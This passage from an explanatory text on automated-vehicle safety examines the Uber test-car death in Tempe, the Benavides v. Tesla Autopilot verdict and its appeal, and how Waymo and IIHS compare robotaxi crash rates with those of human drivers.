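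With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard, so that the operator, Vasquez, could take over. It didn't alert her at the start of that second. Afterwards, the car would brake within the limits if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

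The braking limits mattered as well as the delay. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had before impact. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately under those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

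### The safeguards Uber gave up

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crossings. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests. Testing software that can't yet handle a known hazard may be acceptable, but only if something else reliably catches its mistakes.

Uber's test car was a Volvo XC90, which Volvo sells with automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians, but Uber had arranged for this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system switched on. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact.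 In 17 of the variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber's test car was therefore probably worse at protecting a pedestrian in this situation than a standard XC90.

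Uber withheld emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The concern was sensible, since Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. But withholding braking for a second is safe only if the operator is ready to brake.

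Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, put two people in each car.

### A person paid to watch

While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She looked up one second before the crash, after looking down for about five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and would probably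 have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez or anyone else to respond instantly in such a situation. According to the NTSB's figures, she did not need to respond instantly as long as she was watching. It is much less reasonable to expect every operator to spend hours watching a car that rarely needs help. Researchers call the resulting lapse in attention automation complacency, and have found it in air traffic control, in aviation and on ships. People are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving the software can make the human operator a less reliable backup.

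Suppose a test car makes one potentially fatal mistake per 1,000 hours. An operator who works 40 hours a week will wait about six months for one, and then have a few seconds to react. Until then, nothing rewards her for paying attention. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber's rules allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a compulsory break only after four and a half, and required her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

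A second operator would have helped, though not as much as simple arithmetic suggests. If two people each look away a third of the time, independently of each other, both look away at once only a ninth of the time. In practice, two bored colleagues may distract each other, although few people would stream a television show on shift with a colleague in the next seat.

Uber could also have checked on its operators with the cameras it had installed inside the cars. It usually reviewed recordings because someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules this way, dismissing nine and retraining nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. This omission is hard to defend under Hand's formula, because regularly watching a sample of the footage would have cost very little and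 Uber already knew that some operators broke the phone rules.

### What the board found at Uber and in Arizona

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. The unit never tested Vasquez, the operator, for drugs, even after the fatal crash, although its policy required it. Investigators found no sign that she was impaired, but the omission suggests that Uber did not take its rules very seriously.

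The board said Herzberg's own actions also contributed to the crash. She crossed where signs prohibited it and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. However, a brick feature in the median looked like a path leading to that spot, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash.

The final contributing factor was Arizona's insufficient oversight. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement that the cars met a few basic requirements. Companies that kept an operator in the car didn't have to submit anything, so Uber submitted nothing. Like Uber, the state treated the presence of a human as enough protection.

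### Who answered for the death

A prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reported. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, punishable by up to eight years in prison according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

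NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the hearing. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. This differs from the NTSB's account. It also differs from what Vasquez told NTSB investigators: she said she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this. If the lawyers' version were true, she would still have been looking away from the road, but Uber would bear more of the blame because its own software would have distracted her.

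Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, and she broke a rule she knew, so it is justified to hold her responsible. But she could prevent harm only from her own car. Uber ran 40 test cars in Tempe with 254 operators, and any of the others might also have looked away at the wrong moment. If Uber had kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on, Herzberg would probably have survived even with Vasquez watching television. Uber could also have reduced the danger across the whole fleet by keeping the second operator, reviewing footage of its operators or having the software retain an object's earlier positions. Only Vasquez received a criminal conviction, although Uber had far more power to prevent the harm.

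One reason for this outcome, besides any favouritism towards companies, is that it is easier to prove that one person knowingly broke a rule than to prove a crime by a company whose decisions involved many employees and often had a technical justification. Uber did face some consequences. It lost permission to test in Arizona, and in 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). But because Uber settled with the family, no court ruled on whether its design or supervision was negligent. The NTSB's report can't replace such a ruling, because the agency does not assign blame and the law bars its reports from evidence in damages suits.

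### When the road is the laboratory

Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so the trip that killed Herzberg served only to test and improve the software. This makes its risk harder to justify than that of a self-driving taxi carrying a passenger, which may be replacing a more dangerous driver. A test drive without a passenger usually replaces no journey, so any risk it creates is additional. People on the street may benefit one day if the software becomes safer than human drivers, but they bear the risk now without having been asked.

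A reasonable minimum duty is therefore to make a test car no more dangerous to other people than the same car with an attentive human driver. This standard applies to the software and its safeguards together, so developers can meet it with immature software. The NTSB similarly reasoned that a developer should expect experimental software to fail, so the danger depends on how many other layers of protection there are. Uber fell short because it removed layers while the software still needed them.

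Uber could have discovered this particular flaw more safely, even if cars can learn to deal with real people only on real roads. Experts had always warned that such learning would mean crashes, according to a magazine feature reproduced by the AI Incident Database. But Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company could have used their recordings of earlier jaywalkers to check whether the software handled them properly. After the crash, Uber took its test cars off public roads for nine months. In a simulation of the crash, a version of the software from that period braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers already knew about the case, so the result doesn't show that the new software was safe in general. But it suggests that they could have fixed the fatal flaw without exposing anyone else to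 it.

A clean record on the road also cannot establish that testing is safe. If each of the 50,000 trips covered the full 11.2-mile loop, the fleet had driven about 560,000 miles there without killing anyone. By the calculation used earlier for the hospital robot, this shows with 95% confidence only that the cars' death rate was below about one per 190,000 miles. At that rate, a motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year would kill someone about every 16 years. Test drives can reveal faults, but developers need other evidence of safety before starting them. The NTSB had made this point to the US Department of Transportation in 2018, when it called for a definition of system safety before pilots on public roads.

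An independent body should also review that evidence, because the people exposed to the risk can't refuse to take part. Even a careful developer is in the position that Douglas and colleagues call domination if it alone decides how much risk to impose on them. A regulator that can refuse a permit gives those people some protection, though they still haven't individually consented.

### What Uber changed, and what testers had to show

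Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, a speed at which a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph. The NTSB reports that the updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the one-second delay, even when braking could only soften the impact. Uber's radars had interfered with Volvo's emergency braking system, so Uber moved them to another frequency, which allowed the system to stay on.

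Uber also put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber created a separate safety department and allowed any employee to ask for testing to stop.

When the NTSB finished its investigation in late 2019, the United States had no federal safety standard for automated driving. The road safety agency, NHTSA, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require every tester to submit an application that included a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application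 before granting a permit.

Other states had already gone further. Pennsylvania's guidance of July 2018, which the Tempe crash strongly influenced, asked for two people in the car above 25 mph, or enhanced training for a single operator. Applying was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state did so, and officials asked each for more information or clarification. California required developers to get a permit and report each year how often the automated system disengaged. Critics objected that a developer could improve this figure by letting the software keep control when it should hand over, which would make the tests more dangerous. A reviewed safety plan is harder to manipulate this way, although the reviewer has to judge an argument instead of reading a number. The safety case in the United Nations rules of June 2026 takes a similar approach.

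## Tesla's Autopilot and the driver who looked away

Uber could train, film and dismiss the people who supervised its test cars, but a company that sells a driver-assistance system to the public can't choose or dismiss the drivers who supervise it. It has to deal with their lapses mainly through the product's design. The central question in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, was how far that duty goes. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death that its customer could have prevented by watching the road. According to Insurance Journal, it was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

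### The crash on Card Sound Road

Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) summarised the evidence before the trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control kept the car at a distance from the one ahead, and its Autosteer feature kept the car in its lane. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation, which means the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at all times.

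Card Sound Road is a two-lane country road, mostly unlit, and Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph there. McGee overrode the cruise control by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while Autosteer kept steering. A message on the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. He had been trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

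The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before reaching it at his speed. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, found from its video that the car had detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead, 2.2 seconds away. A car braking hard from 62 mph needs roughly 50 metres to stop, so immediate automatic braking could have prevented the crash. An alarm would have helped less, because a driver who took a second and a half to react would still have passed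 the sign at nearly 50 mph, although the Tahoe stood some way beyond it.

In ISO's terms, running Autosteer on a road with a stop sign was direct misuse, and looking at the floor was indirect misuse. Tesla had warned in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but the car still let McGee switch it on.

### What Tesla knew about inattentive drivers

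Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the slight turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. Drivers who ignored its warnings received a "strikeout", which switched Autopilot off for the rest of the drive, but they could cancel it by pulling over and shifting into Park and then back into Drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many less than ten minutes apart, and he often restarted Autopilot this way. He had already received one on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

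After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether a driver was engaged. It considered force on the wheel a poor measure of attention. Tesla did not respond. Meanwhile, owners exchanged tips for defeating the wheel sensor, such as wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, according to Marquette University Law School.

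Tesla had data on this driver misusing Autopilot 23 times, so it could not say, as developers usually can, that it foresaw misuse only in general terms.

### The tests for a defective product

The jury considered two strict liability claims, that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of Autopilot's dangers. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable without having been negligent. Florida courts use two tests for a design defect.

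- **Consumer expectations.** A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect "when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable manner".
- **Risk against utility.** A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The comparison resembles Learned Hand's formula.

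The first test explicitly includes foreseeable misuse, so a carmaker can't defend itself just by showing that a driver ignored the manual. But neither test requires a foolproof product, and under Florida law, a design is judged by the technology available at the time of manufacture. A jury in 2025 therefore had to decide what was reasonable for a 2019 model.

The consumer-expectations test can fail to protect bystanders because it judges a car by what its buyers expect. If every buyer had known that the car would not brake for a parked Tahoe, the car might have passed the test, but Benavides, who had not bought the car or read its manual, would have been in no less danger. The test does give companies a reason not to exaggerate, since the more a company promises, the safer its product has to be. The risk-utility test protects bystanders better because it counts foreseeable harm to anyone.

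On warnings, Tesla relied on the rule that a manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger, and argued that every driver knows he must watch the road. The district court considered the narrower question of whether relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision is obviously dangerous, and Bloom thought reasonable people could disagree. McGee testified that he knew the car wasn't self-driving and that he was responsible for it. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

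The design claim still seems stronger than the warning claim. Under Florida law, an inadequate warning that the user never read can't have caused the injury unless the manufacturer's fault kept him from reading it. The plaintiffs argued that the manual was hard to find because it existed only in electronic form. But the display reminded McGee to keep his hands on the wheel each time he engaged Autosteer. He had also ignored 23 strikeouts, so a better manual would probably not have changed his habits.

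### The verdict

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reported. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and the rest for Benavides's estate. Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million.

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million. Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share of the compensation, though it might have had to under joint and several liability. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

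Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

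### Did Autopilot cause the crash, or only the driver?

Tesla's argument on causation is simple and strong. McGee was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and he was reaching for the phone he had dropped during a call. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching. People dropped phones in cars before Autopilot existed, and other drivers run the same stop sign without it. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that keeping Autosteer off that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. Cummings also accepted that nobody could know whether he would have left the phone alone without Autopilot, and that no study showed Tesla drivers reaching for dropped objects more often than others.

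The plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor, but not that Tesla was the only or main cause. Their experts argued that Autopilot made drivers complacent, and that McGee looked away because he trusted the car to drive safely.

His behaviour fits that explanation. A driver who is steering has a strong reason not to bend down to the floor at 62 mph, because the car may leave its lane within seconds. Autosteer removed that reason but not the danger of the junction ahead. The effect resembles the complacency that investigators found in the Uber crash, except that McGee also believed the car would brake for him. This doesn't prove that he would have left the phone on the floor in an ordinary car, but it makes that likely enough for a jury to consider.

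### Must a carmaker add features its rivals lack?

The plaintiffs alleged three defects: Autopilot worked on roads outside its operating limits, monitored drivers' hands instead of their attention, and did not brake for a hazard it had detected. Tesla replies that it met or exceeded the industry standards of 2019, and that the guidance for Level 2 systems left the driver to decide when and where to use them. It also says that tests of the most advanced cars of that year showed that none could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed.

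The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect a car to restrict where they used Autopilot or to watch them with a camera. Florida law, the Chamber says, does not make manufacturers add features that consumers don't expect. The Chamber also objects that juries judge with hindsight. A feature that was rare when a car was built may be common by the time of the trial, so leaving it out looks careless. The Chamber adds that Tesla could have reduced its legal exposure by offering no driver assistance at all, since nobody claims that every car needs these safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that carmakers developing self-driving features were following the case because they feared liability even when drivers act recklessly.

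The objection is most convincing about braking. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake when nothing is in its way, the problem that led Uber to withhold emergency braking. It is hard to call the Model S defective if no car on sale could have handled the situation.

Tesla weakened that defence with its own publicity. It said in court that the automatic braking was designed only for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary vehicle. But in September 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that the radar would detect anything dense in the car's path and brake for it, even an alien spaceship. He thought the braking would probably work better with Autopilot on. Under a consumer-expectations test, a company has to answer for expectations it created.

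The objection is much weaker for the operating limits. General Motors already confined its Super Cruise system to suitable highways. Tesla says the comparison is unfair because Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but one of Tesla's experts accepted that Tesla could have imposed the same restriction and chose not to. The district court also noted that compliance with industry standards is evidence of a sound design but isn't conclusive. That seems right, because a court can't use a standard that makes the driver responsible for every misuse to decide whether the developer should have prevented some of it.

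It is reasonable to require safeguards only in cars that have Autosteer. A car that can't steer itself doesn't need to check its location, because the driver has to watch the road to stay on it.

In warning about innovation, the Chamber compares Autopilot with no Autopilot, while the plaintiffs compared it with an Autopilot that had better controls. The plaintiffs' comparison is fairer, for the same reason as in the case of the robotaxi's missing sensor. The Chamber would have a stronger case if the controls were so expensive or annoying that drivers stopped using a beneficial system.

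### Compensation and punishment

Punitive damages need a much stronger basis than compensation. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence, and its courts have described the necessary conduct as reckless disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm supporting Tesla, argues that Tesla's conduct was not nearly that bad because the company complied with industry standards, warned drivers repeatedly, studied how they behaved and improved its safeguards. It also points out that the jury placed most of the blame on McGee. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow a punitive damages claim over another Autopilot crash, partly because the system was state of the art and Tesla had warned against misuse.

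The plaintiffs can point to the NTSB's unanswered recommendations, the recorded strikeouts and Tesla's publicity, including a 2016 commercial in which the company told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Tesla's conduct in the lawsuit also damaged its credibility. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Withholding data is serious, but it happened after the crash and doesn't show how recklessly Tesla designed the car. The evidence for compensation is good, but it is much less certain to meet a standard close to manslaughter.

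The amount of punitive damages is also in dispute. Florida limits them to three times the compensation. Bloom based the limit on the victims' full losses of $129 million, which permits up to $387 million. Tesla and its supporters would base it only on Tesla's share of those losses, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue the same in their own brief. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than that share. The table shows what the company would owe under each approach if it remains liable for the crash.

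| Punitive damages | Compensation | Punishment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |

The Chamber objects that, under Bloom's method, a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Florida's Supreme Court also used the reduced figure when it assessed punitive damages in a 2023 tobacco case. But a company that recklessly endangers people is no less reckless because its customer was reckless too, so it isn't obvious why the customer's share of the blame should reduce the company's punishment.

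### The recall, and whether it worked

The verdict compensates two families and may frighten other companies, but it doesn't change any cars, whereas the regulator, NHTSA, can seek changes to all of them. After investigating several Autopilot crashes, NHTSA concluded that the system did so much of the driving that drivers trusted it, but its controls did too little to keep them attentive. It also considered the name misleading. Tesla responded in December 2023 with a voluntary recall, delivered as a software update.

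Cummings thought the recall's software update would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day and so prevented the Key Largo crash. But it came more than four years after Benavides died, and Tesla still did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes since the update. We can't tell from that number whether the recall worked without knowing how many miles people drove on Autopilot in that time. Twenty crashes in a billion miles might be an improvement, but 20 in ten million would probably mean the recall had failed.

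The regulator has since turned to Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that Tesla has also sold on the condition that drivers supervise it. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reported in July 2026 that NHTSA had upgraded an inquiry into how the system handles poor visibility. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles and has become an engineering analysis, a stage that Electrek describes as one step from a forced recall.

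A jury sees one terrible case and may overlook the drivers the system helped. A regulator can study every crash, but it can take years to act and may accept a remedy that omits the most effective control. A developer has less to fear from either if it has already dealt with the misuse it knows about.

### What a developer can fairly be asked to do

A lock-out that drivers can't cancel in a few seconds is the easiest demand to justify. It needs no new hardware, since Tesla was already counting strikeouts. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other main expert, proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts. McGee averaged one every four days, so if suspensions didn't change his behavior, this rule would have kept him off Autosteer only about a third of the time. A rule that disabled Autosteer for the rest of the day after any strikeout would have applied on the day of the crash. The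 system must still warn a distracted driver and slow the car before it stops steering, because switching off abruptly could cause a crash.

We can also reasonably expect a developer to enforce its own operating limits. If Tesla considered Card Sound Road unsuitable for Autosteer, the car's software should have blocked its use there. Otherwise, Tesla should have tested the system on such roads and changed the manual. If limits were enforced, drivers would lose some convenience, and perhaps some protection against drifting out of their lane on country roads. A developer that thinks this loss is too great can make the case with data, but it shouldn't forbid a use in the manual while its software permits it.

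Better monitoring would address the misuse more directly. The sensor in McGee's car detected his hands on the wheel during the 20 seconds before the crash, but it could not detect that he was looking at the floor. A driver-facing camera might have, though it costs money and films people in their own cars. In 2019 carmakers could still dispute whether such cameras were standard practice, so the lack of one in the Model S was easier to defend than its weak lock-out. That defence weakens as the cameras become common.

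Giving a system a truthful name costs a carmaker almost nothing. NHTSA noted that other companies generally use words like "assist", which imply that the driver and the system work together. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Among a million buyers, 7% would be 70,000 people. But a better name might not have helped McGee, who already knew that the car was not self-driving. He mistakenly thought that it would stop for a parked car. To correct that, Tesla would have had to say plainly which obstacles the car would not brake for.

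## Waymo's driverless taxis and the measurement of safety

The Uber and Tesla cars each had a driver who was supposed to prevent crashes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs more than 4,000 taxis without drivers in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. The case for letting these cars on the road rests mostly on statistics. Waymo says that its cars injure people far less often than human drivers do in the same cities, and an outside study supports this. But the statistics still show little about deaths, and a fault that made the cars drive past stopped school buses did not show up in them.

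### Counting crashes fairly

A growing fleet will usually have more crashes each year even if its cars are getting safer, so researchers compare crashes per million miles. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

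Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers also have to count the same thing for both. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits another car has had one crash in 100 miles, so it looks twice as dangerous as the two people, although it crashed as often as each of them did. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for people too, which gives two in 200 miles. It leaves out crashes that its car may have provoked without touching anyone, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either.

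A fair comparison also requires human drivers on similar roads. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways, which its driverless taxis did not use until late 2025. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

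Crash reporting differs between driverless cars and human drivers even more than the roads they use. Until June 2025, federal rules required operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact, and one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers don't report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. To correct for this, Waymo assumes that only 68 of every 100 injury crashes are recorded, which raises the human rate by 47%.

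Even after these corrections, a low crash rate may be due to luck. The number of crashes a fleet has over a given distance varies by chance, typically by about its square root, and researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. For a fleet with 64 crashes, the 95% interval is roughly 48 to 80, or 25% either way. With only two crashes, the interval is 0.2 to 7, which makes the result almost useless. The human crash rate adds very little uncertainty to the comparison, because people drive billions of miles in these cities.

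### The company's own results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than the human benchmarks of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag opened, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was at junctions, where they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (the confidence interval was 87% to 99%). Kusano and colleagues divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo's cars had a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers.

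A peer-reviewed journal published the study, but Waymo counts it among its own research. The company supplied the mileage and reported the crashes to NHTSA. The figures for human drivers came from state records. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation, but they can't independently check how far the cars drove.

Waymo has since updated the figures every few months. They covered 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and over 220 million by March 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported 271.3 million miles by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers. All three updates showed an 82% reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's advantage doesn't depend on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate in the latest update would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%.

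The June 2026 figures also show that Waymo's taxis had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer crashes. This implies about three such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A rough calculation gives a confidence interval of 85% to 99% for the reduction.

### The insurers' study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, published a separate study, *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger. They read the crash reports that operators of driverless cars had sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which a person was driving, they had 736 crashes. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car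 had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged 22% of the crashes reportable or possibly reportable.

Waymo cars driving with nobody at the wheel were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. The researchers took human drivers' crashes from police records and their mileage from the federal government. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company. The study's method and judgements are independent, but it relied on Waymo for this mileage. Waymo's website also quotes IIHS's chief research officer praising the company's openness with data, under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

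This table shows police-reportable crashes per million miles, excluding freeways.

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result rests on two crashes, so the true rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to more than three times the human rate. The San Francisco result, with 25 crashes, is more informative. Its interval runs from about 5% to nearly 60% below the human rate, so the cars were probably safer than human drivers, but perhaps only slightly.

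IIHS estimated that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's December 2025 update put the rate at 7.47, almost six times as high, and chance can't explain the difference. Some of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Most of the rest is probably because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its taxis drive most. IIHS understates how much safer Waymo's cars are if they do spend their time on the most dangerous streets, but Waymo overstates it if its weighting overcorrects for where they drive.

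Waymo's figure for its own cars in the city is also higher, 0.77 against IIHS's 0.31, because IIHS excluded injuries too minor for most people to report. Even if we compare Waymo's higher figure for its cars with IIHS's lower figure for human drivers, the cars appear 39% safer. It is therefore much more certain that the cars reduce injuries than that they reduce them by 90%, as Waymo reports for San Francisco.

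### What the average leaves out

Many Waymo cars drive with nobody inside. Of the 64 cars in IIHS's sample, 31 were empty when they crashed, with no occupants to injure. This helps explain why IIHS found a larger reduction in injury crashes (81%) than in crashes of all kinds (68%). An empty car improves safety if it replaces a car with a driver in it, but not if it is an extra car on the road. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If half of all its miles were empty, Waymo would have 1.34 injury crashes per million miles driven with a passenger, which is 64% below the human rate, compared with 82% when all miles are counted. This comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, since human taxi drivers also drive without passengers between fares.

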